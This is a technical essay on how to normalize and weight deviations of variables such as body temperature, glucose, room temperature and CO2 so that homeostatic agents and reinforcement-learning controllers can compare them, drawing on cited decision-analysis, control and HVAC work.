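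Saaty and Vargas defended such reversals by arguing that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. For instance, a buyer may learn something from a new offer about what the market can supply. But the agent does not learn from plan D how harmful a glucose deviation of 0.6 mmol/L is, so the defence does not apply here.

The obvious remedy is to fix the bounds in advance. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such proposals for TOPSIS, a method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal option and a worst one. For example, the analyst would always normalize a criterion scored from 0 to 10 by those two numbers, whatever the options score. Costa and colleagues object that the true bounds are often unknown. When an option falls outside the fixed bounds, the analyst must either discard it or move the bounds, and moving them makes reversals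 possible again.

They also point out that theoretical bounds can be far too wide, as when scores on a scale from 0 to 100 run only from 15 to 40. Using a sensor's range as the bounds for a robot's variable has the same flaw. In a fever, a rise of 1.5 °C is 1.5% of the range of a thermometer that reads from 0 to 100 °C, but 21% of the range of one that reads from 35 to 42 °C.

Costa and colleagues propose that the decision-maker set a minimum acceptable level and a desired level for each criterion before normalization. The method removes any option that falls short of a minimum and gives no extra credit for performance beyond the desired level. A veto on glucose deviations above 3 mmol/L would remove plan D. A plan that left glucose 1.6 mmol/L from its set point would pass, however, and if the agent took its range from the remaining plans, A would still beat B. A stricter veto would prevent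 that, but the designer would then be deciding how much deviation is acceptable, and the observed range was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

Swing weighting can also prevent the reversal, but the designer would have to set the weights again whenever the range changed. With D on the list, the weight on glucose would need to be ten times as large.

### Standard deviation and interquartile range

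A third divisor is the spread of past readings, usually the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians normally subtract the mean before dividing and call the result a z-score. An agent with a set point should subtract the set point instead, because the mean only describes past readings. If a patient's temperature had averaged 38 °C over the past week, a z-score of zero would correspond to a fever.

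Dividing by the spread makes a variable count for less if it normally fluctuates widely, even if those fluctuations are harmful. Suppose a healthy person and a person with poorly controlled diabetes both have a temperature of 38.5 °C and a glucose level of 8.0 mmol/L. In their past records, temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C for both, while glucose has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L for the healthy person and 2.5 mmol/L for the person with diabetes. Temperature is now 3 standard deviations from its set point in both people, but glucose is 6 standard deviations away in the healthy person and only 1.2 in the person with diabetes. The agent therefore corrects glucose first in the healthy person and temperature first in the person with diabetes, whose glucose gets lower priority because it was poorly controlled in the past.

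Dividing by the spread has some merit for animals. A body that uses energy to keep a variable within narrow limits probably does so because larger deviations are dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin's suggestion that a species spends most of its time in low-drive states also gives some support to this method. But the spread depends on the surroundings and on how well the body regulates the variable, as well as on the danger.

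This is clearer in machines because nothing has adapted their fluctuations to what they can withstand. A robot's motor temperature might have a standard deviation of only 0.2 °C in an air-conditioned laboratory. If the motor warms by 2 °C outdoors, that is a change of 10 standard deviations, but it is probably harmless. The robot's battery might have a set point of 60% and, because the robot drains and recharges it every day, a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An empty battery is then only 2.4 standard deviations from its set point.

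Rare extreme readings distort the standard deviation. An example is a glucose reading of 15.0 mmol/L added to eight readings of 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 mmol/L. The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles, calculated here as the medians of the lower and upper halves of the readings.

| Divisor | Eight readings | With 15.0 added | Normalized deviation at 6.0 mmol/L, before and after |
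|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 3.15 | 4.4 → 0.3 |
| Full range | 0.8 | 10.4 | 1.3 → 0.1 |
| Interquartile range | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.3 → 2.2 |

One dangerous episode makes every later deviation look trivial under the first two divisors. An extreme reading also limits its own z-score, because it inflates the standard deviation. In a record of nine readings, none can be more than $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$ standard deviations from the mean. A single glucose reading of 15 mmol/L would therefore receive almost the same z-score as one of 50 mmol/L.

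*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) compares these divisors for normalizing returns, which are the discounted sums of a policy's rewards on each objective. Its algorithm tries out a batch of policies and scores each one mainly by how far its returns are from the best trade-offs in the batch. That distance combines all the objectives, so the algorithm has to normalize the returns first. The interquartile range worked best because it remained stable when a few policies received a very large penalty for a fatal failure, such as a robot falling over.

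But when most of the policies behave almost identically, the interquartile range and the standard deviation both shrink toward zero, and dividing by either becomes unstable. Kanazawa and Gupta recommend the full range in that case. Sensor readings can cause the same problem. If a motor's overload reading is zero 80% of the time, its interquartile range is exactly zero, even though the other 20% of the readings may be the ones that matter.

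### Correlated readings

All of these divisors treat each variable separately. If two thermometers measure the same body, a sum of squares counts one fever twice. Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, avoids this by taking into account how the readings vary together:

$$D_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-x^{*})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x^{*})}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of readings, $x^{*}$ is the list of set points, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The usual formula has the mean in place of the set point. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the square of each variable's standard deviation, and the other entries measure how each pair of variables moves together. When the variables are uncorrelated, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, with each deviation divided by its variable's standard deviation before squaring.

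The distance does not depend on the units. Suppose someone replaces the readings $x$ with $Ax+b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $b$ moves the zeros. The deviation $d=x-x^{*}$ becomes $Ad$, and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$. The squared distance is then

$$(Ad)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Ad)=d^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{\top})^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,d=d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d,$$

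which is what it was before. This covers changes of unit and also mixtures of variables, such as recording the average and the difference of two thermometers instead of their separate readings. It does require converting the old records as well, since a covariance matrix left in the old unit causes the same error as an outdated tolerance.

For two readings with normalized deviations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

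$$D_M^{2}=\frac{z_1^{2}-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^{2}}{1-\rho^{2}}.$$

If both readings equal $z$, this simplifies to $2z^{2}/(1+\rho)$. Uncorrelated readings contribute $2z^2$, and as the correlation approaches 1 the contribution approaches $z^2$, the amount for a single thermometer. Suppose two thermometers with a correlation of 0.95 both show a fever of 3 standard deviations, while glucose, uncorrelated with either, is 3.5 standard deviations from its set point. Glucose contributes 12.25 to the squared distance. The fever would contribute more than glucose, 18, if the agent ignored the correlation, but it contributes less, 9.2, under Mahalanobis distance because the second thermometer mostly duplicates the first.

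However, Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of readings is, which can differ greatly from how harmful it is. If one of these thermometers reads one standard deviation too high and the other reads one standard deviation too low, the squared distance is 40, more than four times the contribution of the fever. Such a disagreement is rare and probably means that a thermometer is faulty, which cooling the body will not fix.

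The opposite mistake is also possible, where a combination of deviations counts for less only because it is common among the sick. Suppose that fever and high glucose tend to occur together in a hospital's records, with a correlation of 0.5. A patient who is two standard deviations too high on both has a squared distance of 5.3, while a patient who is two standard deviations too high on one and two too low on the other has a squared distance of 16.

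The method also needs enough data to estimate the covariance matrix, and the matrix must have an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if the record contains the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Scales that bend

No covariance matrix can remove the effect of choosing one scale over another when the conversion between them is not linear, as with pH and hydrogen-ion concentration. If the set point is pH 7.4, readings of 7.1 and 7.7 are equally far from it on the pH scale, but their deviations in concentration are about +40 and −20 nanomoles per litre. Dividing both by the same number can turn them into +2 and −1, or +8 and −4, but cannot make them equal in size.

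The mismatch grows with the deviation. If $h$ is the hydrogen-ion concentration at the set point, a fall of $\delta$ in pH adds $h(10^{\delta}-1)$ and a rise of $\delta$ removes $h(1-10^{-\delta})$. The first amount is $10^{\delta}$ times the second. At the edge of the normal range, where $\delta$ is 0.05, the two differ by 12%. At 0.3 the ratio is 2, and at 0.6 it is 4.

Measuring acidity as hydrogen-ion concentration instead of pH can reverse a choice, even when acidity is the only variable. With a set point of pH 7.40, an agent that regulates pH prefers 7.15 to 7.70, because the deviations are 0.25 and 0.30. In concentration, the deviations are +31 and −20 nanomoles per litre, so an agent that regulates concentration prefers 7.70. Converting to percentages or dividing by a range or standard deviation doesn't remove the reversal, because both deviations on each scale are divided by the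 same amount.

Separate divisors for high and low readings can equalize the normalized deviations at two chosen values, but the choice of scale still affects the readings in between. With divisors of 40 and 20, pH 7.1 and 7.7 both have a normalized deviation of about 1 in concentration. However, pH 7.25 and 7.55, which are halfway from the set point to those values on the pH scale, have normalized deviations of about 0.41 and 0.58 in concentration. The designer still has to decide which scale reflects harm better, or find a different curve that does.

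Percentiles avoid the conversion problem because taking a logarithm does not change the order of the readings. An agent could replace each reading with the share of past readings that were closer to normal on the same side. The result would be the same for pH and for concentration, but it would not distinguish between deviations larger than the worst one on record. If the highest temperature on record were 40 °C, then 41 °C and 45 °C would both score 100%. Kanazawa and Gupta rejected ranks because a rank jumps from one value to the next while a policy changes smoothly, and these jumps make it harder for the algorithm to find improvements.

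### A recent combination of methods

Research on agents with several objectives still uses these simple methods. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a model on recorded runs of simulated robots that balance objectives such as speed and energy use. They convert the robots' states to z-scores and scale the actions to between −1 and 1. They normalize the rewards by range, taking the minimum and maximum only from runs with similar weights on the objectives. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

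Range normalization has an advantage over z-scores, which have no fixed upper limit to use as a target. When the trained model controls a robot, Yang and colleagues set the target return for every objective to 1, which represents the best outcome.

The drawback is that the same reward can have different normalized values in different groups of runs. If speed rewards run from 0 to 2 among energy-saving robots and from 0 to 5 among fast ones, a reward of 2 becomes 1.0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. This matters less than it would in a homeostatic agent, because the model uses the normalized numbers as a description of the behaviour it should produce and does not add them up to rank states.

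The evaluation, however, adds up quantities in different units. One measure, sparsity, squares the gaps between neighbouring solutions on each objective and sums them over the objectives. An objective with large numbers therefore dominates the total, just as glucose in mg/dL dominates a sum of squared deviations. Another measure, hypervolume, is the area or volume of outcomes that the solutions match or beat. Rescaling an objective multiplies every method's hypervolume by the same factor, so it cannot change which method comes out ahead. Compared with MODULI, the previous leading method, the new model has a median improvement of about 1% in hypervolume and 29% in sparsity. The larger gain, in sparsity, could change if energy use were recorded in a different unit.

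## Choosing tolerances so that equal scores mean equal harm

Percentages, ranges and standard deviations all remove the unit, but the priorities they produce have little to do with harm. Dividing the deviation by the tolerance $\tau$ can reflect harm better. The normalized deviation $z$ is then 1 at the upper edge of the band and −1 at the lower edge. A temperature of 37.5 °C and a glucose level of 6.0 mmol/L both score 1, so an agent that adds up the squares treats them as equally bad. To make that true, the designer has to choose the tolerances so that reaching the edge of the band does the same harm for every variable.

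Tolerances that equate harm at the edges of the ranges may not equate it elsewhere on the scale. Glucose can't fall below zero, so its score can't go below −5. Five temperature tolerances are 2.5 °C, so the agent would rate blood with no glucose in it no worse than a fever of 39.5 °C. Equal scores mean equal harm everywhere only if harm grows with $z$ in the same way for every variable and in both directions.

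### Bryson's rule and Taguchi's loss

Control engineers face this choice when they design a linear quadratic regulator, a controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squares over time:

$$\int_0^\infty\Big(\sum_i Q_i\,d_i^{2}+\sum_j R_j\,u_j^{2}\Big)\,dt.$$

Here the $d_i$ are deviations and the $u_j$ are control inputs, such as the voltage across a motor. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, recommends Bryson's rule as a first choice of weights:

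$$Q_i=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } d_i)^{2}},\qquad R_j=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } u_j)^{2}}.$$

Each term then equals 1 when its variable reaches the largest acceptable value. For the deviations, this is the same as dividing by the tolerance and squaring, so halving a tolerance quadruples the weight. Tightening the temperature tolerance from 0.5 to 0.25 °C, for example, raises the weight from 4 to 16. A tolerance 10% too small makes the weight 23% too large.

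The rule puts effort on the same scale as the deviations. If the designer accepts at most 100 watts of cooling, running at 100 watts adds as much to the total as a temperature of 37.5 °C. A designer may think carefully about fever and glucose without comparing either with the cost of electricity.

The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong. *LQR Control* (Murray, 2006), a set of lecture notes, advises students to choose weights that give the same "badness" to comparable errors. For a position in metres with an acceptable error of 1 cm, it gives a weight of $(1/100)^2$. The weight should be $100^2$, because with the printed weight the weighted squared error reaches 1 only at 100 metres. In a code example at the end, the target errors are 1 cm in one direction and 10 cm in the other, and the weights are 100 and 10. The ratio should be 100 to 1, because the errors are squared. With the weights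 given, an error of 3.2 cm in the second direction counts as much as 1 cm in the first.

Hespanha warns that Bryson's rule is often just the start of trial and error. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) starts with the rule for a two-wheeled balancing robot, then multiplies the four weights on the robot's state by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1. Multiplying a weight by $m$ has the same effect as dividing its tolerance by $\sqrt m$, so the stated limit of 10 degrees, whose weight is multiplied by 50, works as a limit of 1.4 degrees. After such adjustments, deviations that reach their stated limits no longer receive equal penalties.

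Manufacturers use the same formula but start from money. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi defined the loss from a product whose dimension $y$ misses its target $m$ as

$$L(y)=k\,(y-m)^{2},\qquad k=\frac{C}{\Delta^{2}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the tolerance and $C$ is the cost of a product exactly at the limit. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give the example of a resistor specified as 5 ± 0.10 ohms. If one at the limit costs \$0.30, then $k$ is $0.30/0.10^2$, or \$30 per square ohm. They suggest calculating $k$ at the limit because customers complain there, so companies usually know more about the losses at that point than anywhere else.

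For several variables, Taguchi's losses add up to

$$\sum_i k_i d_i^{2}=\sum_i C_i\left(\frac{d_i}{\tau_i}\right)^{2}.$$

If every variable has the same loss $C$ at its limit, the total loss is $C$ times the sum that Bryson's rule gives for the deviations, and the two rules rank all states identically. If the losses at the limits differ, the rules can disagree. Suppose temperature is 1.5 tolerances from its set point and glucose is 2. The squares are 2.25 and 4, so glucose is the larger problem under Bryson's rule. If the loss at the temperature limit is twice the loss at the glucose limit, the losses are 4.5 and 4, and temperature is the larger problem. The designer could get the same result from Bryson's rule by dividing the temperature tolerance by $\sqrt2$, which makes it 0.35 °C.

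A square is only an approximation to real harm. Joseph (2015) justifies it with a Taylor series, which describes a smooth curve near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on. At the target, the loss is zero and so is its slope, since the target is the minimum. The first term left is the curvature:

$$L(y)\approx\tfrac12 L''(m)\,(y-m)^{2}.$$

This approximation is accurate close to the target, whereas Taguchi's $k$ is calculated from the loss at the tolerance limit. The two give the same curve only if the true loss is quadratic over the whole range. If harm grows with the fourth power of the deviation, a quadratic that is correct at the tolerance limit overestimates harm by a factor of four at half a tolerance and underestimates it by a factor of nine at three tolerances.

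### Where the tolerances come from

A designer rarely has a measured cost for every variable. The usual substitutes measure different things:

| Source | Example | Tolerance it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range in healthy people | Glucose, 70–110 mg/dL | 1.1 mmol/L | Describes what is common |
| Comfort range | Room temperature, 20–26 °C | 3 °C | Describes what people like |
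| Failure limit | Body temperature, 45 °C | 8 °C | Ignores harm on the way there |
| Measured cost | Resistor, \$0.30 at the limit | 0.10 ohm | Needs data on losses |
| Expert judgement | Temperature in the running example | 0.5 °C | Depends on the question asked |

A normal range usually contains the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty is outside it. It is therefore another measure of spread and has the same defect as the standard deviation.

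Comfort ranges are easy to obtain because people can report when they feel too hot. But designers also apply them to equipment. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a band of 20 to 26 °C for people at home, and *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) uses the same band for servers in a data centre. The temperatures at which heat or cold begins to cause harm are probably different for people and servers.

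Tolerances based on failure limits reflect harm more closely, but they ensure that equal scores mean equal harm only at the limits themselves. Between the set point and the limit, one variable may do steady damage while another does almost none until it is very close to its limit.

The worst results come from taking tolerances from different kinds of sources. Suppose the designer sets the glucose tolerance from the normal range, 1.1 mmol/L, and the temperature tolerance from the failure limit, 8 °C. At 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L, temperature scores 0.19 and glucose 0.91. After squaring, glucose counts more than 20 times as much as the fever, even though each tolerance came from a reasonable source.

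### Asking people to compare whole moves

If the harm has not been measured, someone has to judge which band edges are equally harmful. Swing weighting, the method in the British government guidance, is a structured way to make that judgement. The designer asks an expert to imagine a patient at 37.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L and to say which variable should be returned to its set point first. The chosen change, say from 37.5 to 37.0 °C, gets 100 points, and the expert scores the other change in proportion.

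If the move from 6.0 to 5.0 mmol/L also gets 100 points, the edges of the two tolerance ranges are equally harmful. If it gets 50, the glucose edge is half as harmful as the temperature edge. With squared deviations, the designer can correct this by doubling the weight on temperature or by widening the glucose tolerance to 1.41 mmol/L. Both give the same ranking, but only widening the tolerance ensures that a score of 1 means the same harm for every variable.

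The method works only if people's answers depend on the size of the move. If the designer asks about a move from 7.0 to 5.0 mmol/L instead, the score for glucose should go up, and by a definite amount. When harm is $k\,d^2$, a full move of size $\tau$ is worth

$$w=k\,\tau^{2},$$

so doubling the move should quadruple its weight. With harm proportional to the deviation, the weight should double. An expert who gives the same answer as before has, in effect, changed the exchange rate between glucose and temperature.

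Psychologists have tested for decades whether people adjust weights to the range of the options, mostly in choices such as apartments, and people adjust too little. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and changing the range of the options hardly affected the answers. They suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise a weight because the list of options has changed. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that both methods it tested produced smaller adjustments than the theory requires, though inferring the weights by regression gave a smaller bias than asking for them as ratios.

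The form of the question matters a great deal. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on an index that is 0 if people make no adjustment and 1 if they make the full one:

| Question | Range-sensitivity index |
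|---|---|
| How important is each attribute? | 0.12 |
| How much is each whole move worth? (swing weights) | 0.62 |
| How much of one attribute would you give up for another? (trade-offs) | 0.63–0.78 |

*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found the same division, with swing weights and trade-offs responding to the range significantly more than direct ratios or weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process did.

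An index of 0.62 can still be too low. Monat describes someone who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between three cars that cost \$15,900, \$16,000 and \$16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is no better than either of the others on anything except price. Range normalization stretches the \$200 difference across the full scale, and with unadjusted weights the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7.0 to 3.0. (The article prints 0.3 for the Accord, but its own weights give 3.0.) With fully adjusted weights, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94, although it is the wrong choice.

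Monat concludes that people should give plain importance weights and apply them to a scale whose fixed ends the decision-maker chooses from experience, not from the options on the list. A homeostatic agent already has fixed ends in its set points and tolerances, so the range stays the same when the agent thinks of a new plan. But plain importance has the lowest score in the table, and a designer who later widens a tolerance needs weights that respond to the change.

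A trade-off question suits this purpose better. The designer asks what glucose level would be as harmful as a temperature of 37.5 °C, and the answer is the edge of the glucose band. The designer then has no separate weight to keep consistent with the tolerance. Fischer, however, found that trade-off judgements were biased towards the most important attribute, giving it more weight than the other two methods did. The designer could check for this bias with little effort by asking the question both ways, first with temperature as the reference and then with glucose.

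### Bands without a penalty

Bryson's rule penalizes every deviation, however small. Many designers prefer to charge nothing inside the band:

$$p(d)=\max(0,\ |d|-\tau).$$

The two building controllers with a band of 20 to 26 °C use this formula, so a room at 25.9 °C gets no penalty and one at 27 °C gets a penalty of 1. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) applies the idea to simulated agents that need food and water. An agent receives a negative score only when the amount in its stomach is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

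A free zone keeps the agent from reacting to sensor noise and from spending energy on harmless deviations. Taguchi's followers would object to its sharp edge. Maghsoodloo and colleagues point out that resistors of 5.099 and 5.101 ohms are practically the same, although only the first meets the specification. This objection applies less to the formula above than to a pass-or-fail test, because the formula's penalty starts from zero at the edge and rises gradually.

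However, with the free zone, the designer can no longer match harms at the edge of the band, because every variable scores 0 there whatever its tolerance. Those equal scores don't determine how the agent should compare two variables outside their bands. The designer needs a second number for each variable, such as the value at which the penalty reaches 1. For temperature and glucose, those might be the values that would alarm a doctor equally.

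*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system for controlling heating and cooling valves. Its comfort penalty is zero for errors below 0.5 °C and reaches its maximum at 2 °C. Because the penalty is capped there, an error of 5 °C gets the same penalty as one of 2 °C, and reducing the error from 5 to 3 °C does not lower the penalty. The cap prevents one variable from dominating the total, but it also removes the incentive to improve a variable that is already very bad.

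The same system has a one-sided band for energy, which penalizes use above a target but doesn't reward use below it. Its designers explain that rewarding low consumption would let the controller earn reward by closing the valve, even as comfort fell sharply.

A band that is too wide delays the correction. Suppose temperature starts at 37.0 °C and rises by 0.5 °C per hour, the agent begins cooling only when the penalty begins, and the cooling takes an hour to have any effect.

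| Half-width of the free zone | Cooling begins after | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 1 hour | 38.0 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 2 hours | 38.5 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 3 hours | 39.0 °C |

A variable peaks at the edge of the band plus the amount it rises during the lag. To keep it within a limit, the designer must set the edge below that limit by at least the rate of rise multiplied by the lag. With a one-hour lag, temperature can overshoot its tolerance by 0.5 °C even in the narrowest zone in the table.

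An agent that learns the long-run value of its actions can do better, because it can start cooling inside the free zone to avoid a later penalty. To do this, it must have learned how the fever develops, and its discount factor must be high enough for a penalty two hours away to matter. Even then, if energy use is penalized, the agent has no reason to return to the set point. The policy with the lowest total penalty is to hold the variable just inside the edge of the zone, where a small disturbance is enough to push it out. In a building with a free zone from 20 to 26 °C, that means rooms at 20 °C in winter and 26 °C in summer.

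### When too low is worse than too high

So far the tolerance has been the same above and below the set point. This is a poor assumption for glucose, since low glucose can cause unconsciousness within hours, while moderately high glucose does its damage over years. The deviation penalty in Candia-Rivera's framework can take a different form in each direction, but the designer has to choose the forms.

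Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, who study diabetes, published a specific form in 1997. For a glucose level $G$ in mg/dL,

$$f(G)=1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right],\qquad r(G)=10\,f(G)^{2}.$$

The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end, and squaring the result gives a risk that is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and rises in both directions. For 50 mg/dL, $\ln G$ is 3.912, which becomes 4.387 when raised to the formula's exponent, so $f$ is −1.50 and the risk is 22.5. For 180 mg/dL, $\ln G$ is 5.193, which becomes 5.964, so $f$ is 0.88 and the risk is 7.7. The risk at 180 mg/dL is about a third of the risk at 50 mg/dL, even though 180 is slightly farther from the zero-risk point.

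The constants reflect judgements about equal harm: they assign the same risk to 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk of 100 to both 20 and 600. A designer could give 70 and 180 equal risk more simply by using a quadratic loss with two tolerances, 42.5 mg/dL below the zero-risk point and 67.5 above it. The next table scales that loss to 7.7 at 70 and 180.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Glucose (mmol/L) | Kovatchev's risk | Quadratic with two tolerances |
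|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 100 | 36 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 22.5 | 17 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 112.5 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 32 |
| 600 | 33.3 | 100 | 402 |

The two columns match at the edges of the range but differ outside it. Under the quadratic, a reading of 600 mg/dL is 11 times as bad as one of 20, while under Kovatchev's function the two are equally bad, as are 50 and 250. Separate tolerances for high and low readings are therefore enough only if readings seldom leave the range.

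The function also conflicts with the running example, because the risk is lower at the upper edge of the band than at the set point. The risk is 1.7 at the set point of 5.0 mmol/L (90 mg/dL), 0.06 at the upper edge of 6.0 mmol/L, and 6.9 at the lower edge. An agent that minimized this risk would not lower glucose from 6.0 to 5.0 mmol/L. That makes sense for people who inject insulin, who need a margin against low glucose, but less sense for a healthy body, so which deviations are equally harmful depends on whose body the agent is regulating.

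The constants work for only one unit. If someone enters 5.0 mmol/L as 5.0 without converting it, the risk comes out at about 313, which is easy to notice as a mistake because it is more than three times the supposed maximum. Even when the glucose risk is correct, the designer must put it on the same scale as temperature by deciding which fever is as bad as a glucose level of 50 mg/dL.

### Exchange rates in building controllers

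Buildings present the same problem with temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, which are measured in degrees, percentage points and parts per million (ppm). In *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO controls an air-handling unit, which conditions and circulates a building's air. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes what appears to be the same controller. The controller's reward penalizes only the squared deviation of room temperature from 22 °C, and a fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm.

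This arrangement has two exchange rates between temperature and carbon dioxide. Well below 1,000 ppm, the agent would accept any increase in carbon dioxide for the smallest improvement in temperature. At the limit, the rule allows any temperature deviation to prevent a 1 ppm increase. According to the review, the advantage is that the designer has one fewer weight to choose and the ventilation requirement holds whatever the agent has learned. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to prefer 500 ppm to 950.

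In the simulated tests, the learning agent held the temperature as steadily as a conventional feedback controller and more steadily than an on/off thermostat. It also kept carbon dioxide below 910 ppm at peak occupancy. Because carbon dioxide stayed at least 90 ppm under the limit, the tests provide little evidence of what happens when the fresh air and temperature goals conflict.

Humidity has no term in the reward. Suppose a designer wanted all three variables in one loss and used Bryson's rule with these illustrative numbers, counting carbon dioxide only when it is above its set point:

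| Variable | Set point | Tolerance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 22 °C | 1 °C | 1 |
| Relative humidity | 50% | 10 points | 0.01 |
| Carbon dioxide | 600 ppm | 400 ppm | 0.00000625 |

The weights look wildly unequal, but they say only that 1 °C, 10 points and 400 ppm are equally bad. For small changes, the exchange rate between variables 1 and 2 is

$$\frac{|d_1|/\tau_1^{2}}{|d_2|/\tau_2^{2}},$$

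measured in units of variable 2 per unit of variable 1. It depends on the present deviations as well as on the tolerances. When all three variables are at the upper edges of their bands, cooling the room by 0.1 °C is worth an increase of 0.9 points in humidity or 36 ppm in carbon dioxide. In a room at 24 °C, with 55% humidity and 800 ppm, the same 0.1 °C is worth 3 points or 120 ppm, because temperature is now much farther out of its band than the others.

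This loss no longer guarantees that carbon dioxide stays within the ventilation limit. To cool that room from 24 to 22 °C, the agent would let carbon dioxide rise to about 1,425 ppm. A designer who regards 1,000 ppm as a true limit should keep the override, and could add the soft penalty below that level so that the agent still favors fresher air.

Published controllers also trade comfort against energy, and their constants can make the trade-off differ from what the weights suggest. The data-centre controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* gives power and temperature equal weights of 0.5. It divides power by a constant $E_{\max}$ and the temperature excess, summed over two server rooms, by a constant $T_{\max}$. But it then multiplies the temperature term by 0.005 and the power term by 1. An excess equal to $T_{\max}$ is therefore penalised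 only as much as power use equal to 0.5% of $E_{\max}$. If $T_{\max}$ were 1 °C, the agent would score higher by letting one room reach 36 °C, ten degrees above its band, whenever that saved more than 5% of $E_{\max}$.

An agent can still keep rooms comfortable when its weights favor energy and emissions, however. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) replicates a controller with weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy cost and 0.4 for carbon emissions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible discomfort is penalized only as much as a rise of 25 percentage points in both energy cost and emissions. The trained agent nevertheless had no comfort violations, at an energy cost of \$37.18 a day. Its comfort penalty applies only to occupied rooms outside their band, and keeping those rooms inside it presumably took a small enough share of the maximum energy to be worthwhile despite the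 low weight. The building determines how often the agent has to trade comfort for savings at the rate its weights set.

Some designers don't adjust the scales, so the choice of units determines how much each variable counts. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) sets its scaling constants for energy and comfort both to 1. One unit of energy demand then counts as much as one degree outside the comfort range before any further weighting, so recording demand in kilowatts instead of watts would make energy count a thousandth as much. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty for out-of-bounds actions uses degrees Fahrenheit for temperature and cubic feet per minute for airflow. If the penalty adds the two without weighting them, exceeding the temperature bound by one degree is as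 bad as exceeding the airflow bound by one cubic foot per minute. Converting the same controller to degrees Celsius and cubic metres per second would cut the weight of airflow relative to temperature by a factor of nearly 1,200.

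## Whether an aggregation rule can do without scales

A designer who distrusts every source of tolerances may look for an aggregation rule that does not need them. Whether one exists depends on what the rule must be independent of.

Any function of $d/\tau$ is independent of units, as long as the tolerance is converted along with the reading.

Making a rule independent of the tolerances themselves is much harder. At 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L, the squares of the normalized deviations are 9 and 1, so temperature comes first. If the glucose tolerance were 0.25 mmol/L instead of 1.0, the glucose term would be 16, and glucose would come first whatever units were used. A rule without tolerances would have to rank states the same way in both cases. It would therefore have to be scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying each variable by its own positive constant would not change the ranking.

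Multiplying glucose by 18 can represent either a new unit or a new opinion about how much glucose matters, and the two are easy to confuse. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine the interests of many people into one ranking, usually infer that if a unit is arbitrary, rescaling must not change the ranking. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, notes that he and others have questioned this inference. The doubt is justified for a homeostatic agent, because a rule that contains tolerances can give the same ranking in every unit without being scale-invariant.

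### The weighted product

Scale-invariant rules do exist. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives an example with Dutch pollution figures from 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kg per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The table shows two ways of averaging them, first with phosphorus in kilotonnes and then in units a tenth as large. (The article describes the smaller unit as 100 kg, but its figures fit 100 tonnes.)

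| Average | Phosphorus unit | 1980 | 1985 | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Kilotonnes | 258 | 255 | Fell |
| Arithmetic mean | 100 tonnes | 1,635 | 1,650 | Rose |
| Geometric mean | Kilotonnes | 253.5 | 249.0 | Fell |
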